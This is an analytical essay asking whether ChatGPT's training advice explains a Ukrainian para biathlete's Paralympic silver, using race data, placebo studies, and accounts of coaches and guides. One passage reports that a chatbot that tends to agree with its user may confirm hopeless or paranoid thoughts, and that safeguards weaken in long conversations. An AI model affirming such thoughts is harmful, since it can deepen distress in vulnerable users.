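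The best-known trial of a chatbot for mental health is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more in the Therabot group.

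That is a large effect, but people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which tends to make any treatment look more effective. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in if someone was in danger, a safeguard ChatGPT users don't have.

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) describes a Ukrainian trial that compared a chatbot with human therapists for 104 women with anxiety disorders who lived in active war zones. Some used a purpose-built chatbot called Friend every day, and the others saw a therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with the therapist, depending on the scale. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time. Still, it suggests that a chatbot could be useful to someone in Murashkovskyi's situation who can't easily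 see a therapist, for example at a training camp.

Tests of general-purpose models have been less encouraging. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, by Luettgau and colleagues, describes a larger trial later in 2025 with 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and others chatted to it about hobbies. Three-quarters of those who got advice said they had followed it, but weeks later their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. One conversation is very different from six months of them, and these people were not seeking treatment. But the trial is a reason not to assume that Therabot's results apply to ChatGPT.

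Daily use also carries risks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that came to 1.2 million people.

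The danger is greater for someone in serious distress. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and that same month the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also confirm a hopeless or paranoid thought that a therapist would question.

None of the coverage suggests that Murashkovskyi came to any harm, and he had a guide, a coach and teammates around him. For an athlete who trains alone, the more ordinary risk is probably telling ChatGPT about exhaustion or misery and then feeling no need to tell anyone else. The chatbot can suggest a rest day, but it can't see when the athlete looks unwell, as a coach or teammate could.

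### Believing in the method

Fox News quoted Murashkovskyi as saying, "I believe in it, it is a revolutionary technology." That belief may have made him faster whether or not ChatGPT's advice was good.

Researchers usually study how belief affects athletic performance by deceiving athletes about what a pill contains. *Placebo effects of caffeine on sport performance* (Hurst, Hanssen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies in which 257 people took something inert and believed it was caffeine. They performed better than they did without it, by an average of 0.49 standard deviations. In the four studies that measured the time to complete a task, the effect was 0.38, though the true figure could be close to zero. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and none of the studies had a low risk of bias.

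Estimates for other placebos vary widely. Brietzke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance*, looked at 13 reviews and found average effects from 0.09 to 0.93. The 0.09 came from trials in which people knew they might be getting a placebo, so doubt probably weakens the effect. *Psychological Determinants of Whole-Body Endurance Performance* cites an earlier meta-analysis with an effect of 0.22 for endurance exercise, compared with 0.40 for all types of exercise. If skiers' times typically vary by two minutes, an effect of 0.22 is about 26 seconds, or a little less than half the time a miss adds. An elite athlete may gain less because he is already close to his limit.

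Belief seems to work partly by making effort feel easier. In 11 of the caffeine studies, people rated how hard they were working, and the placebo improved those ratings by 0.52. Someone who finds a pace easier can go faster before it becomes unbearable. The improvement was larger when researchers persuaded people in more ways, such as by showing them scientific evidence as well as telling them it would help. An athlete who asks ChatGPT why a session will work and gets a fluent physiological explanation is receiving something rather similar.

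Belief in a training plan has more time to affect the outcome than belief in a pill. An athlete who trusts his plan is more likely to finish the last interval, keep the easy days easy and start a race without wondering whether he should have trained differently. Over six months, that trust could make him fitter. But he could get the same benefit from a coach he believed in, and a sceptic who followed the same plan might benefit much less.

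Expectations can also do harm, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Brietzke and colleagues report average effects from 0.37 to 1.20 for people who expected to do worse. If an athlete feels he can't prepare without ChatGPT, an outage the night before a race might slow him down even though he already knows what to do. Saving the plan offline would help.

It's uncertain how far any of this applies to a Paralympic skier. Only four of the 257 people in the caffeine studies were Paralympic athletes, and they were all weightlifters.

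## What the coach, the guide and the team still did

If ChatGPT supplied half of Murashkovskyi's training plan, people supplied the rest, including the guide who skied with him when he won his medal. OpenAI mentions a coach but doesn't give a name. The coach, the Ukrainian federation and Murashkovskyi's teammates don't appear to have commented publicly on his use of ChatGPT.

Murashkovskyi said that without ChatGPT he would have stuck to "classical training, as I've always done, with humans", according to Falkingham's BBC Sport report, *Ukraine biathlete credits ChatGPT for Paralympic medal*. Babel probably rendered the same remark as "classical learning", so Murashkovskyi seems to have meant coaching. ChatGPT therefore seems to have taken over some work that a person would otherwise have done.

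### The guide

Vitaliy Trush was 29 at the time of the Paralympics. He comes from Stryi in Lviv Oblast, the same region as the training base at Sianky. He won a relay silver at the 2015 youth world championships and competed in the World Cup until 2022. At the 2019 World Championships he came 59th in the individual and 94th in the sprint. Few people who race at that level become guides.

After retiring from international biathlon, Trush began guiding vision-impaired cross-country skiers, including at the 2025 Nordic World Championships. It is unclear when he started working with Murashkovskyi. If he started shortly before the six months with ChatGPT, a better guide could explain part of any improvement.

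A guide needs to be fitter than the athlete, because he has to ski at the same speed while talking and checking behind him. Murashkovskyi averaged just over 22 km/h in his silver-medal race, including his four shooting stops.

Alexandr Paťava, a Czech student, guided Carina Edlinger to a gold and a silver at the same Games. In Masaryk University's *MU student wins Paralympic gold* (2026), he says he tells her when they are about to change direction, climb, descend or pass someone, and cheers her on. Most pairs use a microphone and speaker, but he and Edlinger shout. Edlinger can see about two metres ahead. At 36 km/h she would cover that in a fifth of a second, so she depends on his warnings on a fast descent.

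The heat made the descents worse by leaving deep ruts in the snow. Edlinger could hold on to Paťava's pole, but he wasn't allowed to pull her. They fell hard before each of their medal races, so for the one they won, they decided to ski the descents without holding on, which was faster but riskier. Murashkovskyi is in the class with the most sight, so he may have needed fewer warnings, but he had to cope with soft snow too.

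At the range, the guide does much less. The International Biathlon Union (IBU) sets the rules, which Ukraine's federation for athletes with physical impairments translated in *Правила спортивних змагань з пара біатлону серед осіб з ураженнями опорно-рухового апарату* (2026). The guide may direct a vision-impaired athlete to the shooting mat and correct his position before he shoots, but nobody may touch him. The guide then has to withdraw behind a marked line and can't coach the athlete through the shots, because guides may speak at the range only to direct the athlete's skiing.

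Trush could still help with shooting in training, though he had spent his own career aiming by eye. Paťava, also a former biathlete, tried aiming by sound and couldn't hit the target at first. When he thought he heard the highest pitch, his aim was about three centimetres off, and the target is only 21 mm across.

A guide also decides what the athlete needs to know. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Parabiathlete Suyarko wins bronze at the Paralympics* (2026), Dmytro Suiarko, who won bronze just behind Murashkovskyi, says he asked not to hear his position before the last shooting stop. After that stop, his guide offered to tell him, and said they were fourth, two seconds behind third.

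### Teammates, camps and skis

Ukraine sent 25 athletes and ten guides to the Games, its biggest Winter Paralympic team ever (Ivanenko, 2026, *Ukraine to compete with biggest-ever team at 2026 Paralympic Winter Games*). Some of Murashkovskyi's teammates are among the best vision-impaired biathletes in the world. The day before he won silver, three other Ukrainians swept the medals in the men's sprint without missing a shot (Komersant Ukrainian, 2026, *Ukraine swept the podium in the sprint event at the 2026 Paralympics*). His teammate Dmytro Suiarko has been one of the stars of the class since 2014 (Smirnova, 2020, *Dmytro Suiarko blazes trail from Ukrainian village to the world*).

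Training with skiers like these would show Murashkovskyi how fast he was on that day's snow, which is hard to tell from a watch. How often he trained with them isn't public. But two of his teammates, Grygorii Vovchynskyi and his wife Iryna Bui, prepared for the Games at the same camps and won silver on the same day. Vovchynskyi told the IBU that training together had clearly worked.

The war makes camps harder to organise. In the International Biathlon Union's *Grygorii Vovchynskyi*, he says the war has damaged or destroyed more than 800 sports facilities, including a ski base in Chernihiv where the team used to race. Much of the summer training now takes place abroad. Ukrainian airspace is closed, so the team first has to travel by road to a neighbouring country, and its bus once waited 13 hours at the border. ChatGPT could rearrange a training week around such a delay, but people still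 had to get the athletes and their equipment across the border.

The base at Sianky was an advantage. Jakub Twardowski, who coaches Poland's vision-impaired biathletes, would like a similar centre where athletes can live and train in one place. In the International Biathlon Union's *Coach, Guide, Ski Technician*, he says that many of his athletes have nowhere safe to train, and that roller skiing on public roads or short bike paths is often dangerous. Murashkovskyi's weekly ChatGPT prompt listed the facilities available to him, and a Polish athlete would have had fewer to list.

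Twardowski also prepares skis. On race days he gets up at about seven, goes to the wax cabin after breakfast and spends most of the morning testing and waxing skis with the team's other guide. He then guides in the race, cleans the equipment and prepares for the next day. Because Poland has so few staff, athletes sometimes go alone to test their aim while he is still working on the skis.

Mistakes in this work are hard to undo during a race. The IBU rules let an athlete change skis only if a ski or binding breaks, and ban him from applying anything to make his skis glide better. On slush, a poor choice of wax could lose a skier more time than months of better planning had gained him.

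Vision-impaired athletes all race with the same standard rifle, which stays at the mat, so they don't need anyone to prepare one, according to the International Biathlon Union's *About Para Biathlon*. They still need people to help them practise shooting. Mark Arendz, a Canadian world champion in the standing category, has a "massive team" behind him, with his brother and shooting coach, Menno, at the top, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *Mark Arendz shares the "massive team effort" behind Para biathlon success*.

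### Jobs that need someone there

ChatGPT is most useful for work that Murashkovskyi can describe in words or show in a picture:

| Job | What it requires | What ChatGPT could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly plan | Knowing his fitness, recent training and facilities | Write a draft from what he tells it |
| Food count | Weights and labels | Add up the totals |
| Ski technique | Watching him move, then correcting him | Comment on images afterwards |
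| Shooting position | Seeing how he lies and holds the rifle | Suggest things to check |
| Race skis | Trying several pairs on that day's snow | Remind the team what to test |
| Safety on descents | Warning him before each hazard | Very little |

The team had no nutritionist, and Murashkovskyi's coach was away when he first asked ChatGPT for a weekly plan. To be useful in those cases, ChatGPT only had to be better than his own guesswork, but when the coach was there, it had to add something to what the coach already knew.

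Ski technique is the least clear-cut case. Software can analyse movement from video, and Google built such a tool for American skiers and snowboarders before the 2026 Winter Olympics. Having the movement described in words might be particularly useful to someone who can't easily watch a recording of himself. But a coach beside the track can see a fault, suggest a change and find out within a minute whether it worked.

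A coach also has to know which faults to leave alone. Edlinger pulls the trigger with her middle finger instead of her index finger. Paťava worked on Edlinger's technique over the summer, but before the Games they agreed not to change anything major and focused on basics such as breathing and the timing of her shots. A chatbot shown a photograph of her grip might recommend the usual finger, as it reasonably could to a beginner, but that would be bad advice for Edlinger a week before the Paralympics.

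### Will AI replace coaches?

Reporters asked Murashkovskyi whether AI would soon replace human coaches. "Not completely for five to 10 years," he said. "But part of it, definitely."

He is already right about "part of it". Wachholz and colleagues found that some recreational athletes train on plans made by AI, and AI coaches in watches and apps do some of a human coach's routine work. Professional coaches use chatbots too. Laura Harvey, who coaches the American football club Seattle Reign, said in 2025 that she had asked ChatGPT which formations would beat the other teams in her league. It suggested playing five defenders against two of those teams, and she tried it. But she chose whether to take the advice, and her staff had to teach the players the formation.

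The training plans tested by Masagca and by Puce and colleagues had clear weaknesses, so they give less support to replacing a coach entirely. But old models wrote those plans, and badly designed intervals are probably among the easier problems to fix. Within a few years, the quality of the written plan may no longer be a good reason to choose a human coach.

The rest of the coach's job will take longer to automate. Twardowski told the IBU he couldn't divide his work into percentages "because every day looks different". If a chatbot wrote every training plan for his athlete Błażej Bieńko, Poland would still need someone to ski with Bieńko, wax his skis and organise his travel. Bieńko also needs a lot of endurance training, which, according to Twardowski, he doesn't particularly enjoy, and it is harder to skip when a coach is waiting at the track than when the plan is only in an app.

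AI could take work from some coaches sooner than Murashkovskyi forecast, and from others later. An online coach whose clients pay mainly for a written plan and a few comments a week could lose much of that work before 2031. A para biathlon coach is much safer, because a replacement would need to do physical work on snow.

### The case for wider access

AI coaching could help most where people have no coach. A chatbot is available at any hour, answers in Ukrainian and can read out a food label or a page of results to a vision-impaired athlete. A basic plan costs little, but ChatGPT Pro costs about as much as many human coaches charge for online training.

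The worst shortages in para biathlon are of equipment, guides and places to train. Twardowski says that eight years ago Poland had perhaps two rifles for vision-impaired athletes. It now has seven or eight, but still no shooting range adapted for these athletes. A talented teenager there could get a sensible training plan from ChatGPT and still have no rifle, guide or safe road to ski on. Runners need much less equipment, so chatbots will probably widen access to coaching more in running than in para biathlon.

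Coaches can reasonably object that athletes need more from them than a plan. Paťava says that vision-impaired athletes tire sooner because sport demands more concentration from them, and that a coach must think carefully about what to say to each one. A chatbot can adapt its wording, but it may not detect when an athlete has stopped absorbing information.

Under the IBU rules, team staff must sign declarations on their obligations and on anti-doping before their first event, and take an online safety course. The IBU can punish staff who break the rules. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, the athlete has no comparable official to hold responsible.

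### What the rules allow

Murashkovskyi's use of ChatGPT in training doesn't seem to have broken any rule. He described it openly to reporters at the Games and kept his medal. The Olympic AI Agenda, a strategy the International Olympic Committee published in April 2024, promotes AI as a way to give more athletes personalised training, but it doesn't set competition rules or govern the Paralympics.

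During a race, Murashkovskyi couldn't have asked ChatGPT through an earpiece how fast to ski the last lap. The IBU rules apply at the Paralympics unless the International Paralympic Committee decides otherwise. Under these rules, officials check two minutes before the start that the athlete isn't carrying a wireless device for communicating or listening, and an athlete who accepts prohibited help faces disqualification.

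The check is harder to reconcile with the microphones and speakers that many guides use. The rules ban radio and amplification systems in the area where guides wait at the range, so pairs can presumably use them elsewhere on the course. If someone builds a device that can spot a rut and warn the athlete as quickly as a guide, the IBU will have to decide whether it counts as a guide's equipment or as outside help.

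A coach beside the course could also use a chatbot, and the check on the athlete's own devices wouldn't prevent it. Organisers give teams each athlete's adjusted time after every shooting stop, so the coach could enter the times and shout the result to the athlete. But the chatbot would add little, since a coach can subtract one time from another without it.

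## What the race results say about the claim

If ChatGPT made Murashkovskyi a better biathlete, he should have skied faster, shot more accurately, or both. Official results list times and misses separately, so readers can check each one in his medal race and in the three years before it.

### The race of 8 March

Thirteen men started the 12.5 km individual. The last column of the table shows where each of the top ten would have finished on adjusted ski time alone, without penalties for missed shots.

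| Place | Athlete | Class | Misses | Real time | Adjusted ski time | Result | Place on ski time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dang Hesong (China) | NS2 | 0 | 32:30.4 | 31:31.9 | 31:31.9 | 2 |
| 2 | Maksym Murashkovskyi (Ukraine) | NS3 | 0 | 33:41.1 | 33:41.1 | 33:41.1 | 7 |
| 3 | Dmytro Suiarko (Ukraine) | NS3 | 1 | 32:51.1 | 32:51.1 | 33:51.1 | 4 |
| 4 | Iaroslav Reshetynskyi (Ukraine) | NS3 | 0 | 34:18.9 | 34:18.9 | 34:18.9 | 9 |
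| 5 | Oleksandr Kazik (Ukraine) | NS1 | 4 | 35:04.3 | 30:51.8 | 34:51.8 | 1 |
| 6 | Anatolii Kovalevskyi (Ukraine) | NS3 | 2 | 33:38.0 | 33:38.0 | 35:38.0 | 6 |
| 7 | Błażej Bieńko (Poland) | NS3 | 1 | 35:57.6 | 35:57.6 | 36:57.6 | 10 |
| 8 | Nico Messinger (Germany) | NS2 | 5 | 33:55.9 | 32:54.8 | 37:54.8 | 5 |
| 9 | Anthony Chalençon (France) | NS1 | 6 | 38:21.9 | 33:45.7 | 39:45.7 | 8 |
| 10 | Lennart Volkert (Germany) | NS2 | 7 | 33:47.4 | 32:46.6 | 39:46.6 | 3 |

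Murashkovskyi was never close to gold. Dang won by 2:09.2 and could have missed two shots and still beaten him by nine seconds.

Murashkovskyi took silver because he hit all 20 targets. Six men had a better adjusted ski time, but five of them missed often enough to finish behind him. Suiarko skied 50 seconds faster, but missed once and finished ten seconds behind him. Kazik was the fastest of all but missed four times, and would have taken silver with only two misses. Kovalevskyi was three seconds faster than Murashkovskyi and missed twice, and the two Germans missed 12 shots between them.

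One miss would have dropped Murashkovskyi to fourth, behind Suiarko and Reshetynskyi, and two would have dropped him to sixth. So if using ChatGPT won him this medal, it most likely did so by improving his shooting. But shooting hardly appears in the five published prompts, which weakens the claim.

### His results since 2023

He began using ChatGPT in early September 2025, between the Pokljuka and Jakuszyce races in the table below. In a pursuit, athletes ski a short qualifying race and then a final on the same day, with ten shots in each. The table doesn't include every race he entered. For example, it omits the 2025–26 World Cup round in Canmore, Canada.

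| Date | Race | Misses | Place | Behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Jan 2023 | World Championships individual, Östersund | 0 of 20 | 3 | 3:01 |
| 1 Feb 2024 | World Cup sprint, Martell | 1 of 10 | 6 | 2:16 |
| 6 Mar 2024 | World Championships sprint, Prince George | 0 of 10 | 5 | 1:17 |
| 7 Mar 2024 | World Championships individual, Prince George | 0 of 20 | 6 | 3:54 |
| 13 Mar 2024 | World Cup 10 km, Canada | 0 of 20 | 5 | 3:16 |
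| 14 Dec 2024 | World Cup individual, Vuokatti | 2 of 20 | 6 | 3:08 |
| 15 Dec 2024 | World Cup pursuit, Vuokatti | 2 of 20 | 2 | 0:04 |
| 30 Jan 2025 | World Cup sprint, Val di Fiemme | 2 of 10 | 9 | 2:56 |
| 8 Feb 2025 | World Championships pursuit, Pokljuka (qualifying only) | 0 of 10 | 6 | 0:22 |
| 22 Jan 2026 | World Cup sprint, Jakuszyce | 0 of 10 | 1 | Won by 1.8 s |
| 24 Jan 2026 | World Cup pursuit, Jakuszyce | 1 of 20 | 4 | 0:56 |
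| 25 Jan 2026 | World Cup individual, Jakuszyce | – | 3 | – |
| 7 Mar 2026 | Paralympic sprint | 2 of 10 | 7 | 2:40 |
| 8 Mar 2026 | Paralympic individual | 0 of 20 | 2 | 2:09 |

His placings improved. Excluding Pokljuka, his average place was 5.3 in the eight earlier races and 3.4 in the five later ones. Including Pokljuka would make the earlier average worse. He qualified sixth there without a miss, according to IBU's *Vision Impaired Men Sprint Pursuit Qualification* (2025). But he isn't among the first six in the final in IBU's *Ukraine's Triple Gold Triumph at Para Biathlon WCH in Pokljuka* (2025), or among the first four in the next day's individual in IBU's *Gretsch and Kazik's Triplet Triumph Shines at the Para Biathlon WCH 2025* (2025).

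The World Cup gold he mentioned to reporters was in the sprint at Jakuszyce, Poland, so Us Weekly was probably wrong to place those races in Sweden. The date also changes the season plan slightly, because if he raced at Finsterau until 18 January, he had three free days before Jakuszyce, not the nine that the cross-country calendar suggested.

That win also depended on shooting. IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 7.5 km Sprint Competition* (2026) lists Murashkovskyi with no misses and the next four men with two, one, three and two. If a penalty loop took 22–25 seconds, as in Olympic biathlon, any of the four would have beaten him with one fewer miss. Reshetynskyi finished 2.7 seconds behind after skiing one loop, so without it he would have been about 20 seconds faster than Murashkovskyi.

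Two days later, Murashkovskyi shot clean again and qualified third for the pursuit. IBU's *Vision Impaired Men Sprint Pursuit Qualification* (2026) lists him six seconds behind Reshetynskyi. He missed once in the final, and IBU's *Vision Impaired Men Sprint Pursuit Final* (2026) shows him in fourth place. On the last day he came third in the individual, behind Messinger and Reshetynskyi, as IBU's *Rad-Trick! Taras Rad secures three wins at the Para Biathlon World Cup* reports.

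Komersant Ukrainian reports that in his first race at the Paralympics, the sprint, he missed once at each shooting stop and came seventh. He won silver the next day. Ukraine had five starters in each of the three races, but he did not start the pursuit on 13 March, and Ihor Kravchuk raced instead. The World Cup season had ended in January, so the silver came in his last major biathlon race of the winter.

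### His shooting did not change

From January 2023 to February 2025, Murashkovskyi missed seven of the 140 shots in the table. In 2026, leaving out the Jakuszyce individual, he missed three of 60. His accuracy was 95% in both periods.

The results show no sign that his shooting improved, and 95% was already very good. But with only 60 shots, his underlying accuracy in 2026 could plausibly have been anywhere from 86% to 99%, so the results don't prove that it stayed the same.

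He had also shot a perfect 20 out of 20 at least three times before he used ChatGPT. FIS's *Para Nordic Skiing World Championships 2023* (2023) shows that he won bronze the first time. According to RaceTimePro's *Para Biathlon World Championships 12.5km Individual* (2024), he finished sixth with the same score, because his adjusted ski time was almost five minutes slower than the winner's. Six days later he shot another 20 over 10 km and came fifth, according to Kazakhstan Biathlon Union's *Para Biathlon World Cup Final* (2024).

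He hit 20 targets in each of four races and finished third, sixth, fifth and second. To place higher with the same shooting, he had to ski faster relative to his rivals, or they had to miss more.

### His skiing against the same rivals

Race times from different venues aren't comparable because courses and snow vary too much. A fairer test is to compare Murashkovskyi with the same athletes in each race. Individual-format races are best for this because their fixed time penalties are easy to subtract.

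The last individual race in the table before he used ChatGPT was at Vuokatti, Finland, in December 2024. IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 12.5 km Individual Competition* (2024) gives final times and misses, so the comparison also requires the time penalty per miss. Results from the standing class, which raced at the same venue on the same day, confirm that the penalty was one minute (IBU, 2024). Marco Maier of Germany missed twice, and his final time of 36:30.7 was two minutes longer than his adjusted ski time of 34:30.7.

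Murashkovskyi finished in 38:24.1 with two misses, and Suiarko finished in 36:33.3 with one. Without penalties, their times were 36:24.1 and 35:33.3, so Murashkovskyi was 50.8 seconds, or 2.4%, slower.

The table repeats this calculation for the eight rivals who finished all three races. It uses real times, so changes in anyone's class percentage don't affect it.

| Compared with | March 2024, Prince George | December 2024, Vuokatti | March 2026, Paralympics |
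|---|---|---|---|
| Suiarko | 4.9% slower | 2.4% slower | 2.5% slower |
| Reshetynskyi | 6.4% slower | 1.8% faster | 1.8% faster |
| Kovalevskyi | 4.0% slower | 0.9% faster | 0.2% slower |
| Kazik | 2.0% faster | 3.7% faster | 4.0% faster |
| Messinger | 5.4% slower | 0.4% faster | 0.7% faster |
| Volkert | 0.3% slower | 4.5% faster | 0.3% faster |
| Chalençon | 0.3% slower | 11.8% faster | 12.2% faster |
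| Paweł Gil (Poland) | 6.3% faster | 10.7% faster | 7.7% faster |

Murashkovskyi gained on all eight between March and December 2024, but this improvement came about nine months before he started training with ChatGPT.

Between December 2024 and the Paralympics, his performance relative to the eight hardly changed. He gained on four of them, by less than half a percentage point each, and lost ground to the other four, mostly Volkert and Gil. His time without penalties was 2:43.0 faster at the Paralympics than in Vuokatti, while Suiarko's was 2:42.2 faster and Reshetynskyi's was 2:44.3 faster. Almost all of the difference must have come from the course and the snow.

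The Vuokatti race doesn't seem to have been a fluke. The next day he was the third-fastest skier in the pursuit qualifying race before penalties, ahead of Suiarko and Reshetynskyi (IBU, 2024). He then came second in the final, 4.2 seconds behind Reshetynskyi (IBU, 2024). So he was already capable of a World Cup podium without ChatGPT.

If each miss in the Jakuszyce qualifying race in January 2026 added 15 seconds, as it had in Vuokatti, Murashkovskyi was 3.0% slower than Reshetynskyi with penalties excluded. In Vuokatti, he had been 3.1% faster. He also slowed relative to Suiarko and Kovalevskyi between the two races.

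These comparisons are noisy, though. In RaceTimePro's *Para Biathlon World Championships 7.5km Sprint* (2024), Murashkovskyi was 0.8% slower than Reshetynskyi when both shot clean. In the individual race the next day he was 6.4% slower, and he can't have lost that much fitness overnight. Skis, snow, tiredness or a fall can shift a comparison by several per cent, and Vuokatti had compact snow at −17°C, while the Paralympics had slush.

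The results rule out a dramatic improvement in his skiing relative to his rivals. They are still consistent with a gain of one or two per cent, which a good year of training might bring, or with a loss.

### Other explanations for the silver

Chance in shooting alone could explain the medal. If Murashkovskyi hits 95% of his shots, he will hit every target in about 36% of individual races, miss once in 38%, and miss at least twice in 26%. On 8 March, with everyone else's race unchanged, no misses meant silver, one miss would have meant fourth place, and two or more would have meant sixth or lower. At that hit rate, he would have finished without a medal almost two times in three with the same preparation.

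His rivals' misses also involved luck, and the results of the winner, Dang, show how much one athlete's performance can vary. Two months before the Paralympics, at Notschrei in Germany, Dang missed eight shots and finished 10:03.4 behind Messinger, according to IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 12.5 km Individual Competition* (2026). His ski time, after class percentages, was two minutes slower than Messinger's. At the Paralympics, Dang, who Biathlonworld notes had never been on a World Cup podium before, missed none and skied 1:23 faster than Messinger. Five days later he missed four of 20 shots in the pursuit and came seventh.

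If Dang had started training with ChatGPT in January, his gold would have looked like strong evidence that the method worked. Reporters interview medallists, so they are much more likely to hear about a new training method from an athlete who had a lucky day than from one who used the same method and came eighth.

Age and experience probably contributed too. Murashkovskyi was 22 when he won his world bronze and 25 at the Paralympics, an age when many endurance athletes are still improving. Reshetynskyi was 33 and Kovalevskyi 35. Murashkovskyi might have been expected to gain on them over those years whatever planning tool he used.

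His guide is a less likely explanation for any change in the final six months, because by September 2025 he and Vitaliy Trush had been racing together for at least 18 months. He raced with Vitalii Kazakov in February 2022 and Borys Babar in January 2023, and Trush was guiding him by March 2024. The new partnership may have helped with the big gain that year, since it takes time for two skiers to learn to race together.

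A change in classification helped Murashkovskyi win silver. In March 2024, Suiarko, Reshetynskyi and Kovalevskyi were all in the middle class, which then counted 99% of their real time. By December 2024 they were in NS3 at 100%. If Suiarko had kept the 99%, his result on 8 March would have been 33:31.4, and he would have beaten Murashkovskyi to the silver by almost ten seconds. Other changes went against Murashkovskyi. Messinger and Volkert raced at 100% in Vuokatti and at 97% in 2026, which took about a minute off their results over this distance, but they missed too many targets for it to matter.

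Some strong rivals were also missing. Yu Shuang of China, who beat Murashkovskyi in the Paralympic sprint and won the pursuit, didn't start the individual. Neither did Kravchuk, who had finished ahead of Murashkovskyi in the individual races at Prince George and Vuokatti. No Chinese skier finished in the top ten of the Jakuszyce sprint that Murashkovskyi won. Russian athletes were absent as well. IPC's *Östersund 2022 World Para Nordic Skiing World Cup* (2022) lists Murashkovskyi eighth in the individual, directly behind two Russians.

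This makes his placings a poor measure of how much he had improved, though it doesn't make the silver undeserved, since he couldn't control who else competed.

Teammates' progress could also hide an improvement. If all the Ukrainians, including Murashkovskyi, got 2% faster between Vuokatti and the Paralympics, comparing him with his teammates would show no change. Comparing him with athletes from other teams is a partial check. He gained slightly on Messinger and Chalençon and lost ground to Volkert and Gil, so there's no clear sign that the whole Ukrainian team, including him, improved relative to other teams.

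His belief in ChatGPT may also have helped him, which would give ChatGPT some credit. The very rough estimate from placebo research, a gain of 26 seconds, is more than twice his ten-second margin over Suiarko, so trust in his plan could have won him the silver even if the plan was no better than his usual one.

### The best case for ChatGPT

Besides Vuokatti, another reasonable comparison is the World Cup sprint held at Val di Fiemme, the Paralympic venue, in January 2025, before he used ChatGPT. IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 7.5 km Sprint Competition* (2025) lists him ninth with two misses, and he missed twice again in the Paralympic sprint. Three of his teammates also had the same number of misses in both races: Reshetynskyi and Kovalevskyi had none, and Suiarko had one. The number of penalty loops therefore doesn't distort the comparison.

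| Murashkovskyi's time behind | January 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshetynskyi | 2:30.2 | 1:37.8 | 52 s closer |
| Kovalevskyi | 2:05.1 | 1:34.1 | 31 s closer |
| Suiarko | 1:10.5 | 1:24.2 | 14 s further behind |

On average he was 23 seconds closer, or about 2% of the race. Good training could produce an improvement of that size, but it is also well within the normal variation between races. He may have had a bad day in the first race, where he finished ninth, his worst place in the table.

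Recovery is a more interesting possibility, because Murashkovskyi repeatedly asked ChatGPT about it. At the World Championships in March 2024, he skied well in the sprint but lost ground to these three teammates in the next day's individual. At the Paralympics, he gained ground on them the day after the sprint. Allowing 24 seconds for each penalty loop, he was about 4% slower than Reshetynskyi and Kovalevskyi in the sprint and 5% slower than Suiarko. The next day he was faster than Reshetynskyi, almost level with Kovalevskyi, and 2.5% behind Suiarko.

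He probably wrote his race-day prompt that evening, in which case ChatGPT was helping him plan his food, sleep and recovery between the two races. That fits his claim well, but the comparison covers only two pairs of races, and he may have had better skis on the second day. At Prince George, the jury also took 56 seconds off his time in the individual, presumably because he had lost at least that much to a problem outside his control. That problem could have disrupted the rest of his race.

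Better recovery or a calmer mind could also have helped his shooting without raising his season average. An athlete might well be tense the morning after two misses and a seventh place, but Murashkovskyi hit all 20 targets. Someone who believes that a clear plan settled his nerves could reasonably cite this result, although he had shot just as well three times before without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may also have helped Murashkovskyi keep pace with Reshetynskyi and Kovalevskyi, even though he did not gain on them. Both won medals in the Paralympic sprint and were clearly in good form, so he had to keep training well to match them for another 15 months. Without ChatGPT, he might have fallen a few per cent behind because he planned worse weeks when his coach was away, ate too little, or gave up on planning when he was tired.

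This argument is fair but hard to test. If he had gained on his teammates, supporters would credit ChatGPT, and if he had fallen behind, they could say he would otherwise have fallen further. His race results are almost equally consistent with a small benefit, no benefit and even a small harm.

### A study that could settle it

Murashkovskyi couldn't settle the question by experimenting on himself. Suppose he used ChatGPT before some races and not before others, chosen at random, and that his ski time relative to his rivals varied by about 3% from race to race, which is roughly what the results above suggest. A common rule for comparing two averages is:

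number in each group ≈ 16 × (typical variation ÷ difference to detect)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, which is 20 seconds in his silver-medal race, he would need 16 × 3² = 144 races of each kind. At 15 races a year, those 288 races would take 19 years. The method would also miss any benefit that built up over months, because his fitness would carry over from one race to the next.

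A trial with many athletes is much more practical. Researchers could recruit competitive cross-country skiers and biathletes in September, assign them at random to three groups, and follow them until March:

- **Usual coaching:** They train with their own coach and agree not to use a chatbot for planning.
- **Usual coaching plus ChatGPT:** They can use it as Murashkovskyi did, for weekly plans, watch data, food and race days.
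- **Usual coaching plus human help:** They get a similar amount of help from a sports science student, who answers messages and offers a second opinion on the plan.

The third group matters because athletes may do better simply when someone takes an interest in their training or when they believe in a new method. If the ChatGPT group beat the first group but not the third, a chatbot would still be useful, though the benefit would not be unique to AI.

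Everyone would do two time trials at the start and two at the end, on the same indoor roller-ski treadmill, so that snow, skis and rivals couldn't affect the result. Averaging each pair would reduce the day-to-day variation that makes race results hard to interpret. The staff running the tests shouldn't know who is in which group.

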